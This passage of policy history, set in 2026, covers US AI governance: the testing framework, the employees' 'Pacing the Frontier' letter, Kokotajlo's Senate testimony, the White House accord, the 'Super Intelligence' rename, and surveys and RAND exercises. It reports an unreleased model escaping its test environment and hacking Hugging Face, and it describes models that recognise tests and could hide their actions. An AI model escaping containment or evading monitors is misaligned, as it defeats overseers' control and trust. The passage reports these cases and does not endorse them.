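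People who agree on little else objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is sceptical of regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify its tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, said that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules. Chilson's distinction seems right, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, but knowing which models the programme covers or how long the government may keep them would not help it cheat. The Foundation for American Innovation filed freedom of information requests, and a group of Democratic senators demanded to see the framework.

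### Proposals for a receptive moment

People who expected AI to improve itself soon tried to use this opening. In a paper in early June, which Transformer summarised, Anthropic argued that the world needs a way to slow or pause work on frontier models so that society and alignment research can catch up, but it did not call for a pause. It warned that recursive self-improvement might come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", though it said this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

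In a policy blueprint published the same week, OpenAI asked for compulsory CAISI evaluations of the most capable models but did not want CAISI to be able to "approve or block deployments". This position fell between the licences it had asked for in 2023 and the voluntary tests it had asked for in 2025. Officials would learn from the compulsory tests what a model could do, but they would need some other power to stop its release, such as the one Lutnick used against Fable.

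Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and have it license private auditors, who would judge both whether a company followed its own plan and whether its precautions were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. The draft would not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

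In return, the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed it, as did more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the trade might be worth it, because federal expertise takes time to build and waiting for a friendlier Congress would delay that work. Short timelines strengthen this argument, but they also make the trade riskier. If dangerous AI arrives within three years, states could do nothing about its development during the period that mattered most, and oversight would depend entirely on the federal auditors. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. In August, Obernolte was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, his bill with Trahan.

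That summer the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the fullest analysis of automated AI research, in response to AI company employees who had asked the government to prepare to slow such research. IFP found reasonable evidence that full automation was getting closer. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected it by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR projected that AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Evidence on whether automation was already speeding up progress was mixed. Anthropic's measurements showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration.

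IFP therefore proposed a conditional rule. The government would first identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to making existing AI more widely useful. People who disagree about timelines can agree on this rule, because someone who thinks a threshold is decades away loses little by setting it. IFP left the hard part, choosing the thresholds, for later, and the government still had little information about what happened inside the companies.

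Its 23 recommendations included at least $84 million a year for CAISI, better ways to verify what other countries' datacentres are doing, and tighter chip export controls. It recommended extending the American lead to gain "more time and leverage" for managing the risks. This was Amodei's old "breathing room" argument, which had largely disappeared from official documents after Trump took office.

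### Did Washington now expect AGI soon?

Officials were reacting mainly to a present danger, though Platformer called all this the administration's "doomer moment". Trump's order mentions neither AGI nor automated AI research, and its test measures only hacking ability. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) argues for the order on the grounds that models can already find unknown flaws and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. That would have been a good reason to sign even for someone who thought AI progress would stop that summer.

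Officials did accept the much more modest forecast that other developers would soon have models like Mythos. The deadlines of 30 and 60 days make sense only if officials expected the threat to spread within months. They had less reason to doubt this forecast than one about AGI, because competitors only had to repeat what Anthropic had already done. OpenAI did so within about a month.

San Francisco's belief in short timelines may have indirectly helped prepare the response, even though the officials who ordered it didn't need to share that belief. Anthropic's founders had worried for years about what powerful models could do, which probably made the company more prepared to look for dangerous abilities, hold Mythos back and brief the government. CAISI was still there to test later models partly because people with similar worries had defended it in 2025.

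The treatment of internal models is the best evidence that officials did not expect AI to start building its successors within a few years. Officials who expected that would want to know how companies were using their newest models long before release. Biden's 2024 memorandum had at least asked for tests of whether AI could help build its successors, but under the August framework the government preferred to wait until models were almost ready to sell.

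## Calls for a slower pace and the Super Intelligence order, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about using AI to do AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes the signatories as writing that the leading companies thought they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories saw a real risk that AI would then improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. A few days later, Trump's officials finished a testing framework that gave them little information about internal uses of AI such as this.

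Nine weeks later, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies and, on the same day, ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

### What the employees asked for

The list of signatories kept growing. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy made on the day of publication, has 1,134, including 267 who signed anonymously. Mowshowitz soon counted 1,224, and the software developer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

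OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

The employees wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This was a narrower request than many headlines suggested. They did not call for a pause, only for "the option to buy time". The 22-word statement on extinction that many company leaders signed in 2023 had no date, mechanism or policy. The employees' request also had no date, but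 it proposed a policy and focused on automated AI research, a mechanism that briefings in Washington usually leave out.

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slow down. If that is right, promises will achieve little unless somebody can punish a company for breaking them. But a company might be happy to slow down if it could be sure its rivals were doing the same. It would then mainly need a way to check on them, which takes much less power over the industry than punishment does. The employees wrote of "intense competitive pressure", which fits either case. Companies also have a legal reason to want the government involved, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

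The statement came days after news that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Gathering a thousand signatures probably took longer than that, so the incident is unlikely to have caused the statement, but it must have helped people take the statement seriously.

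### Who should slow down first

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A few days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki believed "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He could hold this view and still support releasing a new model that week, but not scaling at full speed for many more years. By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its work on frontier models.

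On 4 September, the state lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest frontier AI safety laws wrote to the companies, asking them to immediately set up an agreed framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). The lawmakers thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. The employees had asked Washington to make a slower pace possible, but the lawmakers wanted the companies to arrange one themselves.

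Washington was not keen on the employees' proposal. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). His position conflicted with much of what the employees wanted, whether or not he was responding to them.

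Trump's objection was different. He told CBS in November that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not put the country "in a deep second position", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log of his remarks on the subject. This is a good objection to the United States slowing down alone, and Vance had made it in 2025, but it is a poor objection to an international arrangement, which would aim to slow China as well. The main difficulty is whether anyone could enforce such an arrangement, and the employees had asked for the tools to do so to be developed.

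### Kokotajlo's testimony

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified on 30 September before Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management. The Commerce Committee had not advanced the AI testing bill that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, but Hawley could choose the subject of hearings in his own subcommittee.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He called this a personal guess and said it was unclear when they would succeed. OpenAI was aiming to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, so Kokotajlo, whom officials might have dismissed as a doomer, was if anything slightly less optimistic about the technology than OpenAI.

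Kokotajlo worried that people would lose track of what was happening. They already manage AI systems roughly as they would employees. Once AI does the research, he argued, they will be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the staff's own explanations while everything speeds up. He gave three reasons to expect misbehaviour to become harder to detect. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, researchers are losing the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading it, and models that are very good at hacking may be able to hide what they have done. The models that attacked Hugging Face had apparently received reasonable scores on alignment tests.

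In 2023, Amodei told the Senate that the long-term threat to humanity was too abstract to make policy about directly. Kokotajlo could now describe that threat by pointing to an incident that had already happened. The incident makes the danger easier to believe, but because people noticed and stopped it, it is only partial evidence for a future one that they would not notice.

He asked first for much more transparency. METR had investigated only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and had spent six days on the premises. He also wanted AI companies to move computing power away from automating research. Recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he gave the example of cutting that share to 10%. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower prices and do safety research.

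That would leave a company with a fifth as much computing power for research. If its total computing power triples every year, the amount for research would return to its old level after about a year and a half, and would stay that far behind where it would otherwise have been. So even a drastic cut would delay automated research more than prevent it. The delay might still matter, especially if it came just before AI began to do most of the research.

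Kokotajlo's two requests depend on each other. He noted that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but he said they had not meaningfully done so. If they were sincere, he argued, progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow. This is a fair test, but people outside the companies can apply it only if they can see measurements of that progress.

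His spoken testimony described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI and did not mention China. That race accounts for much of the pressure on both companies, but he did not address the objection most officials would raise, that China could catch up. The British institute estimated that recent Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind at hacking. If American companies alone gave up a year and a half of growth in research computing, they could lose that lead.

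The best available account of the senators' response comes from commenters on Kokotajlo's post. One viewer of the two-hour hearing reported that Hawley wanted AI companies to be clearly legally liable for harm their technology causes. Kokotajlo apparently thought this necessary but insufficient, because the rewards for reaching AGI first are so large and penalties come long after the harm. Another viewer was surprised by how many politicians were "saying the thing". Both commenters admired Kokotajlo, so their impressions may be generous.

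Hawley's preference is weak evidence that he believed the forecast, because liability for harm makes sense whether research automation is two years away or twenty. It works better on the longer timeline, because a company can learn from lawsuits over small accidents before it can cause a large one. On the shorter timeline it may not have time to learn, since a case over a 2027 accident might still be in court at the end of 2028.

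### The accord

Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the day before the hearing, along with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for fixing problems.

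The accord placed no legal duties on the companies. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Vance similarly argued that day for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

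The accord went further than Trump's June order, which dealt only with models' hacking ability. The signatories agreed to monitor alignment during training as well as after release, and to make sure their models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". Such behavior is a modest form of loss of control. The accord also covers models before public release, which the August framework mostly didn't. But the wording was probably influenced more by recent events than by forecasts, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

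The accord gave people who wanted a slower pace only part of what they had asked for.

| Request | Who made it | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| International work on tools for slowing automated research | Company employees | Nothing |
| An agreed framework for pacing development | State lawmakers | Regular meetings on safety standards, but no agreement on pace |
| More transparency | Kokotajlo | Outside auditors, who report to a committee of the company's board |
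| Less computing power for AI research | Kokotajlo | Nothing |

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House announced on 3 December, after meeting with the companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The White House set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet all its 2026 commitments without a completed audit or any technical controls in place.

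Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that negotiated these dates. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, and the accord closely resembles the way such companies have their accounts audited. That system has worked reasonably well, partly because financial auditors apply common standards, answer to a regulator and can face lawsuits from investors. Under the accord, however, companies choose their own AI auditors, and nobody has yet agreed what tests a model should have to pass. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released earlier in the year would deal with part of this problem by having the Commerce Department's testing centre license the auditors.

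The task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. His membership could help if the companies ever wanted to agree on a slower pace, since such an agreement might raise antitrust concerns.

### A new name for all AI

In Executive Order 14434, also dated 29 September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" wherever the law allows. They must not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. The order does not change statutes, and agencies need not rewrite old regulations or contracts.

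Accounts differ on what the new name means. Some confuse it with the ordinary word for AI far beyond human ability. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that for now it covers exactly the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, although a summary at the top of the page calls them "superintelligence". The text of the order supports Dickey's explanation, because it borrows the definition in an existing federal law, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. That definition is broad enough that the executive branch's new name applies even to a junk email filter.

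The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition in draft legislation and to say whether it should replace the legal definition of AI. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition and mentioned no other. Kratsios may have submitted a proposal privately, but only Congress can change the statute. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He would reserve the term for large language models that were close to superintelligence or had reached it.

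Trump's reasons for the change had little to do with timelines. A week earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order praises systems that "amplify human ingenuity", whereas people in San Francisco who talk about superintelligence usually mean systems that could work without it, which is why they worry about controlling them.

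Government agencies therefore adopted the name without adopting the belief. Until September 2026, an official who wrote about superintelligence had quite possibly come across the argument from Bay Area researchers. When Representative Jill Tokuda used the word in 2025 to repeat Mark Beall's warning, for example, it showed that she had been listening. In an agency document, the word now shows only that somebody followed an instruction. Agencies also took time to make the change. The government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence" on 2 October, but by 29 October it had dropped "AI" completely. In December, the State and Energy Departments were still using both names on the same pages. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

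The confusion could matter more than most disputes about names. In November Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and within a month Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Someone could consistently agree with both, because Trump was supporting an industry that includes email filters and Sanders wanted to stop systems that surpass human beings. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in the older sense when he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. An official passing on that warning now has to explain first that it is not about the Super Intelligence on the department's website.

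Trump came slightly closer to the older meaning on 4 December. According to Giella, he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, then praised the new name as more accurate. He may have been echoing the worry about control, or joking.

### What would show that China wants to slow down?

In the CBS interview Trump also said that President Xi was "all in to SI, as I call it". Before the order, saying that Xi was all in on superintelligence would have meant roughly what Jacob Helberg claimed in 2024, that China was racing towards AGI. Under Trump's definition, the remark means only that Xi is enthusiastic about AI, which nobody disputes. A listener who missed the difference could easily take the remark as confirmation that the race to superintelligence was under way.

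Trump's remark is therefore weak evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and it doesn't show whether Chinese leaders would accept a slower pace. Better evidence would have to come from Chinese officials. A hypothetical example would be a warning in an official Beijing journal that AI could escape human control once it began to improve itself.

Such a warning would weaken the version of the race framing in which talk of restraint is naive because Chinese leaders care only about getting ahead. Officials in Beijing who feared losing control of AI would have their own reason to want an agreement. But a journal article wouldn't commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind gains from persuading the country ahead to slow down. Officials who took self-improving AI seriously might also race harder to build it. American company leaders have feared superintelligence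 for years and kept building towards it, so fear alone might not stop their Chinese counterparts.

How much a warning like this should change an American official's mind depends on what the official already believed. In the earlier example with invented scores, racing and holding back are equally good if China has a 50% chance of racing and American conduct does not affect China's. An official who had put that chance at 55% would need to lower it only a little to prefer holding back, but one who had put it at 90% would need much stronger evidence than a journal article. A Chinese offer to let inspectors see what its largest datacentres were running might be enough, if there were a reliable way to inspect them.

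## What defence think tanks and officials believe, 2025 to 2026

In early September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts. Their median date for AGI was 2032. Most earlier evidence about officials' beliefs comes from speeches, interviews and hearings, where people often have reasons to sound more alarmed or more relaxed than they are. IST kept the survey answers confidential, so respondents had less reason to do this. But it mostly asked people who already worked on AI.

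### Who answered

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an IST survey of more than 70 questions. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of the 111 people who completed it, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included retired generals, former senior directors at the National Security Council and some serving officials. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

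IST acknowledges that such a sample probably contains too many people who think AI is important. If all 111 respondents answered the question about AGI, about 70 of them expected it by 2032. The share among everyone IST invited could then be anywhere from 20%, if none of those who didn't reply agreed, to 88%, if all of them did.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the project behind it. They launched the project in October 2025, the same month FLI's statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that this could be safe. IST says that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and there is no sign that FLI interfered with the answers, though it may have influenced which questions seemed worth asking.

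IST collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. It started about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, a striking advance in AI. It finished days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, so respondents had not yet heard of the best-known case of a model escaping its test environment.

### What they expected

IST defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligent ones as significantly surpassing people in all of them.

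| Question | Middle of the answers | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | 2032 | 63% said by 2032, 80% by 2035 |
| When will AGI give way to superintelligence? | 2038 | 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | 33% | The middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | Evenly split | 39% were confident, 39% sceptical |
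| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | Below 10% | 26% said at least 10% |

The median date for AGI falls between Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians from April 2026. It is 15 years earlier than AI researchers' median in 2023, though many of them would probably have given an earlier date by 2026. One of IST's respondents borrowed a Bay Area slogan to complain that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". Others thought the concept of AGI was useless for policy, or that companies manipulated it to attract investment.

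A median forecast of 2032 is still later than Anthropic told the White House to expect, and it gives a five-year security programme a better-than-even chance of finishing in time.

Some respondents seem to have found it hard to express a forecast as odds. IST asked them for the years by which each development had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Seventeen gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% year later than the 50% year. IST kept their middle dates and discarded the others.

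Most respondents gave much lower odds of a catastrophe than the 33% figure for loss of control, and a majority put the chance of extinction below 1%. They may have counted less serious failures as AI operating outside human control, which arguably includes a model that breaks out of a test for a few days.

IST itself overstated some of the results. Its most quoted finding is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 45%, about 25 people, chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and 16% chose the same range for both, which doesn't show which figure was higher. Yet the report says elsewhere that most experts placed the risk above their limit. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*,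 quotes the report's lead author telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", but half of them had put the chance at 33% or less.

Respondents did not generally want to race. On speed versus safety in AI development, 29% leaned towards speed, 32% towards safety, and 38% chose a balance. If everyone answered both this question and the one on AGI timelines, at least a third expected AGI by 2032 but did not favour speed. Only 10% wanted to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. Most (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

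### Sprinters, marathoners and sceptics

A year earlier, *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) had sorted people working on AI and national security into three camps, mainly by how soon they expected AGI. Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, thought each camp's expectations led to a different policy.

| Camp | Expectation | Policy | Cost of being wrong |
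|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI is imminent and gives the first country a lasting lead | Huge datacentres for training models, strict chip controls, money taken from other weapons | China pulls ahead in industry after the US has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI |
| Marathoners | AI spreads unevenly from sector to sector, without AGI by 2030 and possibly ever | Wide adoption, smaller datacentres near users, closer work with allies and India | The country has to speed up late |
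| Sceptics | AGI is decades away, if it comes at all | Ships and long-range weapons, with AI only where it clearly helps | The US falls behind in a technology that may be decisive |

Webster recommended the marathoners' policy for the time being, because it would be the easiest to adjust. He put Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk among the sprinters, along with Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser. He counted William Hannas, one of the first people at Georgetown's CSET, as a marathoner. Buchanan had also worked at CSET, whose launch Open Philanthropy funded, so people from the same think tank disagreed about AGI.

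Webster thought marathoners were the largest camp among experts in both the United States and China. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* gives almost the opposite account, complaining that national security circles see a sprint to AGI that somebody will win within the next few years. Both accounts are impressions and may describe different people. IST's median respondent falls between the two camps, expecting AGI later than sprinters do but with more confidence than most marathoners.

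Webster's scheme leaves out people who expect AGI soon and therefore want to slow down, such as Kokotajlo. The thousand employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 wanted at least the option to slow down. Webster mentions "doomerism" only briefly, as something that benefits technology executives. In his account, people who expect AGI soon want to race, but many of IST's respondents evidently disagreed.

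### Two moonshots

RAND's AGI initiative runs a series of crisis exercises called Infinite Potential, which test what people would do if the date of AGI's arrival were settled. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* dates the initiative to December 2023. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the game works. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, usually playing senior members of the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president. The crisis then changes, normally for the worse, and they discuss it again and make another recommendation. RAND sets the events 12 to 18 months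 in the future and tells players to assume the world is otherwise much as it is today.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one exercise. Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

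The players wanted to know whether either claim was credible, and the government had no quick way to find out. Many recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to secret data. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hinder its programme or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The more strongly players believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, the more aggressive a response they wanted, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

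The exercise can't show whether the players believed AGI was close, because RAND had told them it was. RAND chose a near date to study a near-term crisis, and Girven describes the purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". The scenario also included a Chinese crash programme, the part of the race framing with the least evidence behind it, so any player who recommended racing was responding to a programme RAND had invented.

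The exercise shows that people who accept the same date can still disagree about policy. To learn what players believe, RAND could ask them before they start how likely they think that date is. It could also give some groups a scenario in which the Chinese programme lasts one year and others a scenario in which it lasts ten. If the groups gave nearly the same advice, the date would not be the reason for it.

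In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and players later learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Players thought the United States would need to prepare its military quickly against China if China was the attacker, but cooperate quickly with China if a rogue AI was. They didn't think it could do both, so their most urgent task was to identify the attacker. An official who always thinks of AI as a contest with China could easily prepare for a conflict with China when the attacker was a rogue AI.

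RAND's reports on these exercises are a better guide to what informed people think than to what officials think. Of the 50 players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the same session. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The programme has since grown, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials.

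### How RAND stopped asking when

RAND's analysts have disagreed in print about AGI, but their advice has come to depend less on a predicted date. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, July 2025) argued that leaders should prepare for disruption whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's progress. It still gave a rough period, warning of events that could force decisions "this decade, if not during this presidential term". *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, November 2025) compared six possible strategies and ended with "no-regret" steps, measures worth taking however AI develops.

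RAND's April 2026 review of forecasting declined to endorse any date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues wanted officials to treat AGI as they treat a war over Taiwan, which the Pentagon plans for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They noted that some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years and that, if those forecasters were right, much of the preparation RAND was recommending might come too late.

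The review proposed signs to watch for rather than a date. It said officials should revise plans based on slow progress if AI completed several-week software projects by itself or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and keeping options open, rather than winning the race or slowing it. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, from September 2026, applied similar thinking to superintelligence. Jack Clark, who is a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral reader, summarises it in some detail in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

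The strategy compares seven approaches, which range from American dominance to joint development with China, a verified global halt, and hardened settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. Which is best depends on five unknowns:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree to hold back
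- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can suppress other countries' AI programmes

RAND concluded that the United States should spend money now to keep its choices open. It recommended safety research, tools for tracking AI and computing power at home and abroad, ways to verify international agreements, reform of security agencies and emergency plans. RAND's emphasis on a stable security architecture resembles that of *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

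The year superintelligence arrives is not one of the five unknowns, although the first is close to it. But the stated aim is "humanity's survival with agency through the transition to Superintelligence", which more or less assumes a transition will happen. In 2025 Chorev and Predd wrote only of the "possible emergence" of AGI. RAND's strategists had become less committed to a date, but they were planning for a much more extreme technology.

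Clark thought current American policy was closest to the approach RAND calls acceleration, which relies on competition to produce safety as a by-product. He compared it to improving a car's engine without adding brakes. The comparison was a little unfair, since Trump had already ordered a voluntary testing system in June, but it reasonably described where most of the effort was going.

### A meeting in the Capitol

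Members of Congress heard a similar argument for planning without a predicted date for AGI. On 18 September 2025 about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes the discussion without attributing remarks to individuals. The Future of Life Institute partnered with the federation and paid for the event. The institute supported both of the main attempts to find out what Washington thinks about AGI, and RAND sent experts to this one, so the two attempts are not fully independent of each other or of the people spreading the idea.

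Participants gave widely varying dates for AGI, and some thought it too distant or too incoherent to deserve attention. Most agreed that uncertainty was a reason to prepare early. They doubted that a Manhattan Project would work, since private companies in many countries do most AI research and publish much of it. They also questioned whether China was racing to AGI. China's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through industries such as manufacturing and healthcare, and several speakers thought competition between American companies was driving the race more than either government.

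The federation's six policy options were clearer definitions, government testing, crisis planning, information from companies, a coordination centre modelled on the one for counterterrorism, and closer work with allies. Officials could adopt all six without believing in a particular AI timeline, but the options don't cover whether to sell chips to China or slow down automated research.

### What a plan without a date can decide

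Officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on some measures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a coordination centre costs $100 million a year and would prevent $5 billion of damage if AGI arrived that year. The centre is worth funding if the chance of AGI arriving that year is above 2%. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 50% chance of AGI within six years, which is roughly the view of IST's median respondent, means about 11% a year, and a 25% chance within ten years means about 3%. Both are above 2%, so people with either view would have reason to fund the centre.

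Suppose that cancelling a new fighter aircraft costs the equivalent of $20 billion a year in lost security, and that spending the money on AI instead would be worth $100 billion if AGI arrived that year. Cancelling the aircraft makes sense only if the chance of AGI arriving is above 20% a year, or about even odds within three years. On these figures, one of Webster's sprinters should cancel the aircraft, and the two people above should keep it.

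Planning for a range of dates has therefore replaced belief in a particular date mainly where preparation is cheap. For expensive choices, officials still need to judge how likely the different dates are, and a list of no-regret steps can let them put off that judgement. The odds may also change quickly. In November 2026 the trade publication Defense One ran a report, headlined *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

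RAND advises officials to watch for warning signs of such changes, but the most important sign, how much AI research is done by AI, is visible mainly inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues wanted the companies to measure it in a standard way, and recognised that no company would be keen to be the only one sharing its results. Until the companies share them, officials who follow RAND's advice will have to rely on the companies to tell them when to change the plan.

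## Which theories of policy influence fit the record

Like many officials before them, those who depend on AI companies to tell them when progress is speeding up have to make decisions about something they don't understand well, and the people who do understand it want particular decisions. *Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas's opening article for a 1992 journal issue on the subject, calls groups of experts who gain influence in this way epistemic communities.

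In Haas's account, officials turn to such experts when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. The experts explain what is causing the problem, and officials use that explanation to work out their country's interests. The experts' influence lasts longest if some of them take jobs in government. One of his cases was the ozone layer. Few leaders could judge for themselves what refrigerants were doing to the upper atmosphere.

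### Are AI safety researchers an epistemic community?

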